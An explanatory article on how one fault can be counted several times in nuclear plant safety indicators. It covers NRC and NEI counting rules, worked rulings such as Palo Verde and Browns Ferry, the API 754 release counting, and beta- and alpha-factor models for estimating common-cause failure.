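# Common-cause failures and double-counting in aggregated safety indicators

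## What safety indicators count and what a shared fault is

A safety indicator is a number, computed from recorded events or measurements, that people use to judge how safely an operator runs a system. Many regulators count failures and act when the count reaches a set value. Double-counting means treating several records of one fault as separate pieces of evidence, either in the indicator or in a decision based on it. Suppose a cooling-water pump at a power station stops, and two emergency systems cannot work without the water. Staff record two failures, one for each emergency system. A regulator whose rule is to intervene after two failures will then intervene, even though only the pump broke.

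Nuclear engineers have long had rules and models for this problem, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects commercial reactors, has argued over it with the industry for more than twenty years. The same problem can arise when judging AI systems. One leaked set of test questions can raise a model's score on several benchmarks, and one faulty model behind several products can lead to multiple incident reports.

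The pump example simplifies a real counting rule. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, issued a reporting guideline for US plants (NEI, 2001) that includes a case in which part of a plant's service-water system, which carries heat away from other equipment, is out of action for three hours. An emergency generator, a heat exchanger and two pumps depend on that water, and each belongs to a different safety system. The plant had to report three hours of unavailability for each of the four systems, so a three-hour outage added twelve hours to the reported total. The possible double-counting of support-system failures was one of the problems that led the NRC to replace the indicator.

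### Indicators, thresholds and redundancy

That indicator measured unavailability, which is roughly the number of hours a piece of safety equipment was out of service when the plant needed it, divided by the total hours the plant needed it, over the previous twelve quarters. An illustrative table in the NEI guideline follows one train, a complete set of pump, valves and other parts that can do its share of a safety job. The train has been out of service for 424 of 25,176 required hours, or 1.7%. Staff then discover a fault that had gone unnoticed for 500 hours. Some older outages drop out of the three-year window in the same quarter, but the fault still raises the total to 871 hours, or 3.5%, which is over the threshold at which the NRC pays closer attention.

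An action threshold is a value of an indicator, or a combination of indicators, at which a set response is due. *Integrated Industry Initiating Event Indicator* (Rasmuson, 2002), a talk on industry-wide trends, separates action thresholds from early-warning thresholds, which alert the regulator to a change that may point to worsening safety. The difference matters because a false early warning wastes some of an analyst's time, while a false crossing of an action threshold can send an inspection team to the site.

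Three hours is about 0.01% of 25,176 hours, so the service-water outage would barely have changed the four indicators that counted it. But a long outage could push several indicators over their thresholds in the same quarter, and anyone reading the results would mistake one weak system for several.

Nuclear plants rely heavily on redundancy, having more equipment than the job needs so that the function survives a failure. The capacity of each train matters as well as the number of trains. Three trains that each supply half the required flow can lose one and still do the job. If one is in maintenance and another fails, the remaining train supplies only half the required flow, whereas a full-capacity train would supply all of it.

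A front-line system performs a safety function directly, such as pumping water into the reactor. A support system provides what front-line systems need to stay available, such as cooling water, instrument air or cooling for the pump room. One support system often serves several front-line systems, so a single fault in it can lead to many records.

Redundancy is worth most when failures are independent. For two failures A and B,

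P(A and B) = P(A | B) × P(B),

where P(A | B) is the probability of A given that B has happened. This reduces to P(A) × P(B) only if B makes no difference to the chance of A. Suppose that each of two pumps fails on one demand in a hundred. If they are independent, they fail together once in ten thousand demands. If instead the second pump fails in one out of ten cases where the first does, they fail together once in a thousand demands, ten times as often. Each pump's own failure rate is the same in both cases, so an engineer who looks at the pumps one at a time will not notice the difference.

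### Common-cause failures, cascades and duplicate records

A shared fault is one underlying defect, error or condition that produces two or more recorded events. The best-studied kind is the common-cause failure. The NRC's *Common-Cause Failure Database and Analysis System*, a manual from 2007 for the analysts who sort plants' failure reports, has four criteria for it:

1. Two or more individual components fail, become degraded, or have a deficiency that would have made them fail if a signal to start or move had come.
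2. The failures fall close enough together in time to make the success of the mission in the plant's risk model uncertain.
3. They come from a single shared cause and coupling mechanism.
4. They lie within the component boundary, the agreed line around the parts that belong to each component.

An event can qualify even if nothing fails during an emergency. For example, it is enough that two valves would have stuck if they had been needed.

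The condition on timing refers to a probabilistic risk assessment, a model that estimates the chance of accidents such as damage to the reactor core. In such a model, a component's mission is the period for which it must work once the plant needs it. In the NRC's view, failures that share a cause but are too far apart to threaten a mission have little or no reliability significance. That is sensible for estimating risk, but it excludes some failures with a shared cause that matter when counting events. Suppose the same bad water corrodes two pumps, and one fails this spring and the other next year. The pumps would not both have been out of action in the same emergency, so this is not a common-cause failure, even though both failures have the same cause and fall inside a three-year indicator window.

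The cause of a shared fault is different from its coupling mechanism. In an example from the manual, two pressure relief valves fail to open because their setpoints, the pressures at which they should open, are too high. The cause is human error, and the coupling mechanism is whatever led to the error at both valves, perhaps one technician using the same wrong figure. Better training might make wrong settings rarer at every valve without reducing the fraction that are shared. Having two people set the valves separately would target the coupling. The NRC classifies coupling factors as quality, design, maintenance, operation or environment.

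*On the definition of common-cause failures*, a note in the technical journal *Nuclear Safety*, started from the premise that the field had no standard definition. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has used a much shorter definition, multiple failures of components from shared root causes. Taken on its own, that wording would include the two corroded pumps. Two databases with different definitions can therefore hold different numbers of common-cause failures for the same plants.

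A cascade is the failure of one system because another system it depends on has failed. In the NRC manual's example, a valve on a pump's suction line does not open. The pump starts without enough water, the liquid in the line flashes to steam, and the pump may suffer damage that remains after someone has freed the valve. The manual reserves the word "cascade" for failures of this kind. It treats a pump's loss of electric power as functional unavailability, because the pump will run again as soon as the power returns. The NRC's *Independent Verification of the Mitigating Systems Performance Index (MSPI) Results*, a 2005 study of a replacement for the old unavailability indicator, uses the term more widely and describes support-system failures in general as cascading onto front-line systems. The wider sense is useful for counting because both kinds of failure produce a record against a system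 where the trouble did not start.

Under the NRC's definition, the stopped cooling-water pump in the opening example is a cascade, not a common-cause failure. The NRC's analysts exclude cascades from common-cause failures because the risk model already has an explicit link between the cooling water and each system that needs it, and counting that link again would overstate the risk. The two can also occur together. If silt blocks both of a plant's cooling-water pumps, that is a common-cause failure of the pumps, and the resulting loss of the front-line systems is a cascade.

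A duplicate record is one event that staff have entered twice, and it involves no dependence between machines. US plants have reported failures both to the NRC, in licensee event reports, and to an industry equipment database, so the NRC's analysts compare the two sources and remove repeats. Clerical errors can also cause double-counting. When the NRC checked the data that 20 reactor units had submitted in the 2002–2003 trial of the new index, it found cases in which plants had counted failures or demands twice or more. Because the failure rate is failures divided by demands, an extra failure makes equipment look worse and an extra demand makes it look better. Merging two real failures that had one cause loses information, but deleting a duplicate does not.

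The fact that two records are close in time is poor evidence that they share a fault. *FAQs* (2004), a collection of the NRC's answers to plants' questions about counting, describes a case with an unplanned change in reactor power and a scram (a rapid shutdown). Operators changed power because of a cooling water leak in the generator's stator, its stationary part, while the scram came from a loss of vacuum. The NRC answered that both should count because their causes were different.

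### The Reactor Oversight Process in outline

The NRC uses these counts mainly in the Reactor Oversight Process, its programme of inspection, indicators, assessment and enforcement for operating reactors. Under its current assessment manual, *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026), the NRC uses two kinds of information to judge a plant.

Plants report their own performance indicator figures about three weeks after each quarter ends. According to the NRC's *Performance Indicator Guidance*, plants have used the eighth revision of the NEI guideline since January 2025. When the guideline doesn't make clear how to count something, the NRC and the industry work out an answer in public meetings.

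Inspection findings are deficiencies found through the NRC's inspection programme. They cover matters that a count captures poorly. For example, the NRC uses inspections, rather than its current index of safety-system performance, to assess failures of several components at once, including common-cause failures, and conditions that ordinary tests cannot reveal.

Indicators and findings are both rated by colour: Green for very low safety significance, White for low, Yellow for moderate and Red for high. An indicator's colour depends on which thresholds its value has crossed, and a finding's colour depends on an assessment of its significance. A table called the Action Matrix then converts the colours into a level of oversight. A plant with only Green results receives the ordinary inspection programme. Worse combinations lead to additional inspections, meetings with more senior officials and,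 at the extreme, an order to shut down.

One fault can therefore be counted more than once in either of two places. Within an indicator, several records of the fault can add up and change the indicator's colour. In the Action Matrix, the fault can count twice if it turns an indicator White and also leads to a White finding. The NRC tells its staff not to count both in that case.

### Two ways to get the count wrong

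An analyst who counts one fault several times may trigger a response that the evidence does not support. Inspectors then spend limited hours looking for a pattern of poor maintenance or management, when the counted failures may all come from one pump. The plant also receives a worse public rating than its conduct warrants. If this happens often, operators have reason to dispute the counting rules and to take the next warning less seriously.

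The opposite mistake is to over-correct, by merging records that had different causes or by ignoring the extra harm that a shared fault does. If the NRC had treated the stator leak and the loss of vacuum as one event, it would have missed one of two separate weaknesses. Merging is tempting because a broad enough description will cover almost any two failures. "Poor maintenance" may describe both without being a single fault that an engineer could repair.

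Over-correcting for double-counting can mislead even when the analyst has identified the cause correctly. Suppose two plants each have two relief valves. At the first, a wrong setting disables both valves for a month before anyone notices. At the second, the valves fail half a year apart for unrelated reasons, each while the other is working, and staff repair each within a day. A tally of causes gives one for the first plant and two for the second, even though the first had no working relief valve for a month and the second always had one. No single count can measure both how well people run a plant and how much protection was missing.

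The NRC's risk analysts allow for shared faults when they assess the significance of a finding. If they find a deficiency in one component, they adjust the probability that it will fail. They also adjust the probability of a common-cause failure, because the same deficiency could have affected all of the component's redundant partners, including any that still work.

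## How one fault becomes several recorded events, and the rules that decide the count

One fault can enter a reactor's safety record several times, and at US plants this happens in five main ways. A support system can fail and disable the systems that depend on it. Redundant components can fail together. A single event can count toward two indicators, or it can count toward one and also lead to an inspection finding. A fault can also persist after an attempted repair and reappear months later. Each case has different counting rules, and several of them require someone to judge whether two records had the same cause.

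Most of the rules are in NEI 99-02, the reporting guideline that an industry task force first wrote with the NRC's staff. NEI's *Regulatory Assessment Performance Indicator Guideline* (2013) is its seventh revision, which plants used from October 2013 until the current eighth revision replaced it. When the NRC and the industry settle a question about how to count something, the approved answer becomes an addendum to the guideline. According to NEI (2024), they had dealt with more than fifty such questions since the seventh revision. The indicators themselves could also change. In a 2026 paper on the NRC website, NEI proposed dropping one of the indicators that count scrams.

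### Failures that spread from a support system

When the NRC began the Reactor Oversight Process in 2000, it used a set of indicators called Safety System Unavailability to judge four safety systems at each plant. The unavailability indicator described earlier was one of these. As in the service-water case, plants counted a support system's outage against every monitored system that depended on it.

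Suppose a plant's cooling water is out of action for 400 hours, and four monitored single-train systems depend on it. Over three years, the plant needed each system for 25,000 hours, and each also had some outages of its own. The threshold in this invented example is 2.5%.

| Monitored system | Own outages (hours) | Own unavailability | Hours with cooling-water outage added | Reported unavailability |
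|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency generator | 300 | 1.2% | 700 | 2.8% |
| Heat removal | 350 | 1.4% | 750 | 3.0% |
| High-pressure injection | 200 | 0.8% | 600 | 2.4% |
| Emergency feedwater | 250 | 1.0% | 650 | 2.6% |

No system would be near the threshold on its own record, but three of the four cross it once the plant adds the cooling-water outage to each. Outages that began in the plant's equipment total 1,500 hours, with 1,100 in the four systems and 400 in the cooling water. The four indicators add up to 2,700 hours because each includes the same 400 hours of cooling-water outage.

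NRC's *Reliability and Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Plant Operations* (2002) is the transcript of a meeting at which the agency's staff explained this problem to its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. John Thompson, a staff member, said that cascading overstated the monitored system's unavailability because the figure also reflected the availability of its support systems. He listed four other problems with the indicators. They were based on the functions in a plant's design rather than those that mattered most to risk, used the same thresholds for every plant, handled failures on demand badly and could exaggerate faults that had gone unnoticed. George Apostolakis, a committee member, remarked that risk analysts had been separating support systems from front-line systems for 25 years.

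If the plant in the example had dropped the cascaded hours and recorded only each system's own outages, it would not have reported the 400 hours without cooling water, because cooling water had no indicator. The staff therefore proposed to monitor cooling water separately, as part of the risk-weighted index that later replaced Safety System Unavailability.

Outage hours also don't show whether systems were out at the same time. Four unrelated 400-hour outages, one after another, would give the same percentages as the table, even though the plant would have lost one system at a time instead of all four at once, as it did in the cooling-water failure. The old indicators therefore overstated the number of faults and failed to show how dangerous the shared one was.

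The question of cascaded unavailability arose again under the new index. In October 2011 the NRC approved a ruling on it, which took effect the following April, and NEI clarified several passages of the guideline so that plants would not pass unavailability from one system to another.

### Redundant components that fail together

NRC's *Archived FAQs* describes a case at Diablo Canyon, a plant on the California coast. Storms can drive kelp and other debris against the screens at its seawater intake. If the screens clog, the plant can lose both pumps that send seawater to the condenser, which turns steam from the turbine back into water. The plant can then lose the condenser too. Operators prepare for such storms by cutting power to 25% or less, a level from which they can shut down the reactor without a scram.

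An equipment log from a bad storm might list two failed pumps and a lost condenser, but the scram indicator would count the resulting scram as one event, regardless of how many parts failed before it. Plants count safety system functional failures similarly. A functional failure is an event or condition that prevented, or could have prevented, a system from performing its safety function, and the indicator is the number reported over four quarters.

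If one of two full-capacity trains fails, the plant normally counts no functional failure. It counts one if both trains fail from one cause, or if a single condition affects several systems. The cooling-water outage in the table would therefore add one to this indicator, even though it disabled four systems.

Counting all failures from one cause as a single event prevents double-counting but hides the extent of the damage. A wiring error that disables one system and a loss of cooling water that disables four both count as one. Federal rules partly make up for this by requiring plants to report any single cause that disables independent trains in several systems, or two independent trains in the same system, so the NRC still learns how far the fault reached.

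It can also be hard to decide what counts as a single condition, especially when the fault is a gap in the design. Exposed safety equipment needs protection because a tornado can throw pipes and planks hard enough to damage it. Suppose engineers find two unprotected parts, an exhaust pipe on an emergency generator and a vent on a water tank. They can reasonably call this one condition if one mistaken assumption in the original design left both parts exposed, but if two design teams overlooked them for different reasons, there are two weaknesses in how the plant was checked. An NRC generic ruling that took effect in July 2016 addresses missing tornado protection as a potential functional failure.

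The same difficulty arises outside the safety systems. A generic ruling from September 2014 concerned concurrent failures under the indicator for workers' exposure to radiation. According to NEI's summary, the eighth revision of the guideline defines "concurrent failure".

### One event that qualifies for two indicators

One indicator counts unplanned scrams, and another counts unplanned power changes of more than 20% of full power. For the scram indicator, a plant multiplies the number of scrams in the past four quarters by 7,000 and divides by the hours the reactor was critical (sustaining a chain reaction). Three scrams in 8,000 critical hours give 2.6, and four give 3.5. The White band starts above 3, so a single disputed scram can change the indicator's colour.

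One fault often produces both a power reduction and a scram, because operators cut power in response and the reactor then scrams. Under the rule reproduced in NEI's *FAQ Log April 2017* (2017), the plant counts only the scram, unless the two events had different causes, in which case it counts both. In an early ruling on a runback (an automatic cut in power) that ended in a scram, the NRC said the plant should not count both.

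The stator leak described earlier was harder to count because it interacted with a second fault. Operators took the turbine off line because of the leak, which lowered the pressure in a tank. Workers had not fully tightened an access cover on that tank, so air leaked in and the condenser lost its vacuum. The licensee argued for one count because the power reduction and the scram were related. The NRC required two because it treated the loose cover as the cause of the scram, even though the power reduction had exposed it. This makes sense if the count is meant to reveal weaknesses. Repairing the leak would not have fixed the loose cover, which could have caused a scram the next time the turbine came off line.

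The NRC reached the same answer in a case that NEI summarised in the 2017 log. The loss of a transformer stopped three of a plant's six circulating water pumps, and the plant's power output fell. After the electricity supply returned, a high pressure difference across the intake screens disabled a fourth pump, and operators tripped the reactor. Both failures involved the same group of pumps and happened close together. The NRC still counted both a power change and a scram, because two separate pieces of equipment had failed.

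In these rulings, "same cause" has in effect meant that the plant had only one thing to repair, so connected events were not merged if they needed separate repairs. This is narrower than the everyday sense of "cause", in which the stator leak did cause the scram.

The count is less clear when people choose to shut a reactor down. In September 2016 the main turbine at Palo Verde Unit 3, in Arizona, tripped with the reactor at full power. Automatic controls cut the reactor to about half power, and operators began to lower it to 12%. Eighty minutes after the turbine trip, with power at about 34%, they scrammed the reactor by hand. Managers did not know why the turbine had tripped, and they preferred to shut the reactor down while they looked for the cause rather than hold it at 12% for a long time near the end of its fuel cycle.

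The plant wanted to count only the scram. It argued that the turbine fault had caused both the power change and the decision to shut down, and that nothing else had gone wrong. The NRC's resident inspectors wanted to count both the power change and the scram. They considered the managers' decision to shut down a separate cause, because the procedure allowed a scram but did not require one, and the reactor engineers had been advising operators to keep lowering power.

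The plant has the better argument if the question is how many defects it had to repair, because there was only one. The inspectors' reading also has the awkward effect of giving a higher count to the choice they themselves called conservative. The plant would have counted two events for shutting down, but only a power change if operators had held the reactor at 12%.

The rule for merging events applies only within one reactor's figures. Several reactors scrammed during the North American blackout of August 2003, and the NRC ruled that each had to count its own scram because the scram indicator had no exemption for external events. The plants did not have to count these scrams again under a second indicator, for scrams with a loss of normal heat removal, because that indicator exempted the loss of power from the grid.

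Counting one unplanned scram for each reactor is reasonable, since each reactor had one. But adding up the scrams at all US plants to look for a trend would be misleading. Several plants would seem to have had a bad quarter independently, when a fault on their shared grid caused all the scrams.

### A fault that both an indicator and an inspector record

The NRC's rule against counting both a White indicator and a White finding from the same fault applies only once both exist. The agency has also avoided the overlap by deciding in advance which channel should handle a type of fault, as it did with hidden faults in standby equipment. When a pump fails a test, staff often don't know when it broke. Under Safety System Unavailability, they usually counted it as unavailable for half the time since it was last known to work. For a pump tested every thirty days, that added 360 hours. If nobody had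 tested the affected part for a year, it added 4,380 hours, or about 17% of the 25,000 hours in the example above.

An outage of that size could turn the indicator Yellow or Red. It would then stay there for three years, because the figures covered twelve quarters, and smaller problems during that time would make no visible difference. By 2002, as Thompson told the NRC committee, the staff were assessing these faults through the process for rating inspection findings instead of the indicator. Each fault was then assessed only once, and the indicator could still respond to later failures.

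Halving the interval was also a guess, and staff could sometimes make a better estimate. Stephen Rosen, a committee member, gave the example of a valve that doesn't move because an unqualified worker repacked it the previous afternoon. The system was then out of service for a day, no matter when it was last tested. A plant can therefore avoid greatly overstating the downtime if it knows how the fault began, but it has to use the guess if it investigates poorly.

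### A lasting fault that turns up again

The guideline's rules for functional failures deal with repeats by asking plants to look at what they knew and whether they had declared the system operable, meaning fit to perform its safety function, between one failure and the next. Consider a valve that sticks because of a badly made part:

- Staff notice the problem, attempt a repair and declare the system operable, but later find that the valve would never have worked. The plant counts more than one failure, even if it describes them all in one event report.
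- Staff notice the problem and declare the system inoperable. If the valve sticks again before they declare it operable, the plant does not count the repeat.
- Nobody knows about the part until the valve sticks during a test. The plant counts one failure, however long the fault has been there.

The physical fault is the same in all three cases, so the count can't measure physical faults alone. The first case has an extra failure because the repair was unsuccessful. There is a good argument for including it, because people misdiagnosed the problem and then relied on equipment that did not work. But the second record doesn't help estimate how often valves of this type break, because it involves the same bad part.

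The rule gives plants a reason to delay declaring a system operable after a doubtful repair. That is probably healthy, and the delay is limited because a plant's licence restricts how long the reactor can run with an important safety system inoperable.

Another rule goes further in merging records. If staff discover other problems while investigating one functional failure, they still count one failure, even if the new problems have different causes. Two unrelated defects can therefore produce a count of one, the reverse of the decision on the stator leak and the loose cover. The rule over-corrects by design so that a thorough investigation doesn't worsen the plant's indicator and give managers a reason to keep investigations narrow. NEI mentions no change to these rules in its summary of the eighth revision.

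### Who decides, and what the reporting plant stands to gain

The plant makes the first decision about the count, because it collects and submits its own figures. A resident inspector who disagrees can challenge the count, and the plant can then send a formal question to a working group of NRC and industry representatives. The NRC also counts a request to change the guideline as a formal question. The group's answer takes effect only once the NRC approves it.

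Deciding how to count a failure can take a long time. A breaker failed at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 2016. The plant submitted its question in November, and the working group finalised the answer in April 2017. That was almost thirteen months after the failure, longer than the four quarters the indicator covers.

The Browns Ferry case also shows how little the count can depend on cause. Workers had taken an emergency cooling system out of service to repack a valve. While testing the valve, they operated it so many times that contacts in its motor breaker overheated and fused, and the valve would no longer open. Because this system has only one train, the stuck valve disabled the whole function. The plant submitted an event report only after the NRC cited it for failing to do so.

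The plant accepted the violation but argued that the failure should not count in the indicator, because the fault had not existed while anyone was relying on the system and staff had found and repaired it before returning the system to service. The senior resident inspector disagreed because the breaker had not been part of the planned maintenance. The violation concerned the missing report, not the breaker, so merging it with the failure would have hidden a weakness in the plant's reporting.

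In their answer in the NEI log, NRC staff explained that a plant does not have to report a new fault created during maintenance if it repairs the fault before returning the system to service. They concluded that the plant's proposed exemption was unnecessary. But because the plant had submitted a report, they ruled that the failure, a fused breaker, should count in one indicator. The plant had left the same failure out of another indicator, the risk-weighted index, which normally excludes failures caused by maintenance work.

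Tying the count to the report means the NRC does not have to argue about the same event twice. But a plant that reports a doubtful event out of caution can end up with a worse indicator than one that decides no report is due. This gives plants a reason not to report doubtful events, although they risk a violation if a report was required.

Plants have an interest in low counts, because a worse colour brings more inspection. In the disputes over the stator leak, Browns Ferry and Palo Verde, the plant argued for fewer counts and the inspectors for more. The same was true at Salem Unit 2 in New Jersey, where operators tripped the reactor during tests after a control rod had dropped into the core. The inspectors wanted to count the trip as a scram, but the reactor had already stopped sustaining a chain reaction, and the NRC agreed with the plant that it did not count. The archive also lists four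 questions from Turkey Point, Columbia, Arkansas Nuclear One and Grand Gulf, dated 2013 to 2020, whose titles describe them as exemption requests.

This is good evidence that plants contest counts that hurt them, but weak evidence about how honestly they report in general, because a plant that accepts a count against itself has no reason to submit a question. The plants also did not always win, and because the arguments are public, it is harder for a plant to get a favourable reading quietly.

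The effect on operators may be the more serious concern. In one case the NRC considered, operators were reducing a reactor's power for a planned shutdown by manual scram at 25%. At 28%, they heard of a problem that they thought would soon trip the reactor, so they scrammed it at once. The problem turned out to be minor. The NRC counted the scram as unplanned because it happened above the power level in the procedure. A rule based on power level is easy to apply consistently, but here it penalised a cautious decision to scram three percentage points early.

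According to NEI, one aim of the oversight process was to keep subjective judgement from being central to it. The rules come close to achieving this for a count of scrams. When a count depends on whether events had the "same cause", the rules can't remove the judgement. The rulings mainly make it visible and allow later cases to follow earlier ones.

### How the oil and chemical industries count a release

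Refineries and petrochemical plants have a different way to avoid counting one accident as several. The basic unit in the American Petroleum Institute's Recommended Practice 754, a standard for process safety indicators, is a loss of primary containment. This is an unplanned or uncontrolled release of material from the pipes, tanks and vessels meant to hold it.

A release belongs in Tier 1, the most serious category, if it has at least one of several consequences. These include an injury that keeps a worker off the job, an official evacuation of the neighbourhood, a costly fire or explosion, and the escape of more than a set quantity of material within an hour. If a pipe bursts, the vapour catches fire, two workers go to hospital and the authorities evacuate nearby streets, the company counts one Tier 1 event. It does not count the release again in Tier 2, the category for less serious releases.

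The company can record the extra harm separately using the standard's severity weighting, which adds up points for different kinds of consequence. The burst pipe therefore scores much higher than a leak that exceeded the quantity threshold but hurt nobody, and a reader can see both that one release occurred and that it was a bad one. The NRC's count of functional failures has no such score, so a fault that affects one system looks the same as a fault that affects four.

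This approach works well for one release with many consequences, because people can usually agree on where a release began. But it doesn't show whether separate releases share a cause. If two pipes made from the same bad batch of steel corrode and burst a month apart, the company has had two releases, and someone still has to examine the steel to find out whether they had the same cause.

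## Estimating shared failures when the cause is uncertain

Engineers who examine two failed parts can't always tell whether one fault caused both failures. A part may be too damaged to examine, or a report may list wear as the cause without explaining why the part wore out. Estimates of how often redundant equipment fails together still have to include such events, because shared failures contribute heavily to the loss of safety systems. Reliability engineers therefore give shared failures a separate probability, and their records allow an event to count as partly shared.

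### A separate probability for shared failures

Take again the two redundant pumps that each fail on one demand in a hundred (p = 0.01), and so fail together once in ten thousand (p² = 0.0001) if they are independent. In the beta-factor model, a fraction β of each pump's failures comes from causes that disable both pumps, and the rest are independent:

P(both fail) = ((1 − β)p)² + βp.

With β = 0.1, the independent part is 0.000081 and the shared part is 0.001. The total is 0.00108, almost eleven times the estimate for independent pumps. The rougher formula p² + βp gives nearly the same answer, 0.0011, because the shared term is much larger than the independent one.

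If failures were independent, a third identical pump would cut the estimate by a factor of a hundred, to one in a million. In the beta-factor model, it lowers the estimate by only about 7%, from 0.00108 to 0.00100, because a shared cause would disable the third pump too. The plant would probably gain more from having different people maintain the pumps than from buying a third.

The model needs only a pump's failure rate and the fraction of its failures that are shared. In its handbook for risk analysts, *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), the NRC suggests using the model when information on shared failures is scarce or a simple estimate is enough.

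### Groups of three or more

The beta-factor model has only two outcomes: one component fails alone, or the whole group fails together. That is enough for a pair, but a shared fault can also disable two diesel generators out of three. The alpha-factor model, which the NRC uses in its own risk models, has a separate parameter for each number of failures. In a group of m components, αₖ is the fraction of failure events in which exactly k components failed:

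αₖ = nₖ / (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₘ),

where nₖ is the number of such events. To turn these fractions into probabilities, let Qₜ be the total probability that a given component fails. Let Q₁ be the probability that it fails alone and, for larger k, let Qₖ be the probability that a shared cause disables one particular set of k components. If staff test the components at staggered times,

Qₖ = αₖQₜ / C(m − 1, k − 1),

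where C(m − 1, k − 1) is the number of sets of size k that contain a given component. In a group of three, each component belongs to two pairs, so Q₂ = α₂Qₜ/2, while Q₁ = α₁Qₜ and Q₃ = α₃Qₜ. If any one of the three can do the job alone, the probability of losing the function is

Q₁³ + 3Q₁Q₂ + Q₃.

The first term covers all three components failing separately. The second covers two components failing together while the remaining one fails separately, which can happen in three ways. The last covers all three failing together from a shared cause.

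The NRC works through an alpha-factor example with three emergency diesel generators, each of which has a 2.68% chance of failing while it runs. One generator fails alone in 98.6% of failure events, two fail together in 1.1%, and all three fail together in 0.35%. The chance of losing all three in a way that involves a shared failure is about 0.000105, nearly six times the 0.000018 chance of three separate failures. In a beta-factor model with the same data, every shared failure counts as a loss of all three generators, so the estimated chance of losing all of them rises to about 0.0004, more than three times the alpha-factor result.

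Many plants use a related method, the Multiple Greek Letter model, which extends the beta factor with further fractions. The first, γ, is the fraction of shared failures that reach a third component. These fractions are hard to derive directly from failure records, so analysts usually calculate them from the alpha factors.

The alpha-factor model needs more detailed records than the beta-factor model. For each event, an analyst has to know how many components were in the group and how many failed. But the alpha factors are ratios of event counts, so analysts can pool records from many plants and combine the ratios with one plant's own failure rate. O'Connor and Mosleh point out in *Extending the Alpha Factor Model* that this approach assumes that the ratios carry over from one plant to another and that the components in a group are interchangeable.

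### How analysts code an event

Staff at Idaho National Laboratory read plants' failure reports and code the events for the NRC's common-cause database. The work involves five steps:

1. They identify the failures by comparing reports on similar components at the same reactor unit.
2. They judge whether the failures had a shared cause. They record an immediate cause, such as a maintenance error, and a coupling factor, such as a common procedure. A shared-cause factor expresses how sure they are that the cause was the same.
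3. They judge the timing, using a factor of 1, 0.5, 0.1 or 0 that depends on the mission time in the risk model. Failures of standby equipment in successive tests can still count as shared if both would probably have happened during a single mission.
4. They judge the condition of each component. According to the NRC's *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies*, a guide from 1988, a pump that delivers less than full flow but stays within its margin is degraded. A pump that leaks too much oil but still performs normally is in an incipient state, one that could lead to failure if nobody acts.
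5. They write an impact vector, a set of weights that spreads the event over the possible numbers of components that failed together.

Suppose two of a plant's three diesel generators fail on the same day. An analyst thinks one cause was probably responsible for both failures and gives that explanation a weight of 0.6.

| Explanation | Weight | Single failures | Double failures |
|---|---|---|---|
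| One shared cause | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| Two separate causes | 0.4 | 2 | 0 |
| Weighted total | | 0.8 | 0.6 |

If the causes were separate, there were two events with one failure each, so the weight of 0.4 counts twice. The two failures therefore add 0.6 of a double failure and 0.8 of a single failure to the record. The total is still two failed generators, because 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 = 2.

Suppose the record also contains 20 single failures. The estimated fraction of events that are doubles is then 0.6/21.4, or 2.8%. It would have been 1/21, or 4.8%, if the analyst had treated the shared cause as certain, and zero if the analyst had ruled it out.

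Discovering the true cause would change 2.8% to either 4.8% or zero. The compromise is useful because a database contains many uncertain events, and the errors should roughly cancel out if analysts' weights are accurate on average. For example, about six in ten events with a weight of 0.6 should have had a shared cause. This accuracy is hard to check because investigators could not establish the causes of the events that need weights.

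Judgements about the equipment's condition can matter just as much. Suppose the second generator was only degraded, and the analyst thinks it had a 50% chance of failing in an emergency. The shared-cause explanation then contributes 0.3 of a double and 0.3 of a single, and the other explanation contributes 0.6 of a single. The estimate falls to 0.3/21.2, or 1.4%. Two analysts reading the same report could easily differ by this much.

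Analysts also have to adapt events to groups of a different size. To apply the failure of two generators out of three to a plant with only two, an analyst can imagine removing one of the three at random. In one case out of three, both remaining generators are the failed ones, so the event counts as one third of a double failure and two thirds of a single failure. Going from a small group to a larger one is harder, because if both generators failed at a plant with two, the analyst has to guess whether the same cause would have disabled a third.

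### Sparse data and prior estimates

The NRC counted 341 common-cause failures in the database from 1989 to 2021. *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method* (Wishart, Kiper and Beckton, 2026) gives a total of 434 for the shorter period 1997 to 2020, so the two counts must be based on different selections of records. Wishart works for EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, and Kiper works for the reactor supplier Westinghouse.

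Wishart and colleagues count only 164 events from 2006 to 2020, and 53 of these involved settings out of tolerance. They doubt that such events belong in the database, because the equipment may have been outside the limits in the plant's licence but still able to work. Once analysts divide the remaining events by component type and failure mode, many categories contain very few events.

Because data are scarce, analysts start with a prior, an initial estimate based on broader experience, and update it with the records for a particular component. In the standard method, the prior works like a set of extra events. If it is equivalent to 98 single failures and 2 doubles, adding the diesel example gives 2.6 doubles in 121.4 events, or 2.1%. The estimate would be 2.5% if the shared cause were certain and 1.6% if the analyst had ruled it out. This range is much narrower than zero to 4.8%, but the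 result now depends mostly on the prior.

Those events may have little to do with diesel generators. The NRC used one prior for every kind of component in its 2020 estimates, which it acknowledges could make an estimate too high or too low. It has since derived separate priors for pumps, valves, strainers, diesel generators and other equipment. In the 2025 handbook, it advises analysts to use the resulting estimates wherever shared failures matter, and it planned to build them into its risk models after an update in 2026.

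The prior also introduces some double-counting. The NRC based it on failures from 1997 to 2015 and then updated it with failures from 2006 to 2020, so a failure from 2010 counts in both the prior and the update. In principle, this makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The effect is probably minor, because the prior has little influence on the estimates for components with many records, and components with few records contribute little to the prior.

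### What one failed generator implies about the others

The NRC and the industry have argued for years about how much one component's failure should raise the estimated risk from its working partners when analysts assess an inspection finding. The NRC published a draft of its position in 2011 and the final version, *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure*, in 2018. NRC staff wrote it with Ali Mosleh of the University of California, Los Angeles, who had helped create the alpha-factor model in 1987.

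For two redundant components, the chance that both fail is (α₁Qₜ)² + α₂Qₜ. Once one of them has failed, the chance that the other fails too is

α₁Qₜ + α₂.

In the NRC's example with three diesel generators, the shared-failure probability rises from 0.000105 to 0.0039 after one generator fails, a factor of 37. This increase comes from dividing the original probability by 0.0268, the chance that the first generator fails, as the rule for conditional probability requires. The calculation involves no judgement about what caused the failure.

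With the first generator out of action, the chance of losing the other two would be about 0.07% if their failures were independent. The alpha-factor model gives about 0.46%, counting both shared and separate failures. Most of the difference comes from the small fraction of past events in which all three generators failed. Leaving the shared-failure probability at its original value would therefore underestimate the risk, as the NRC argues.

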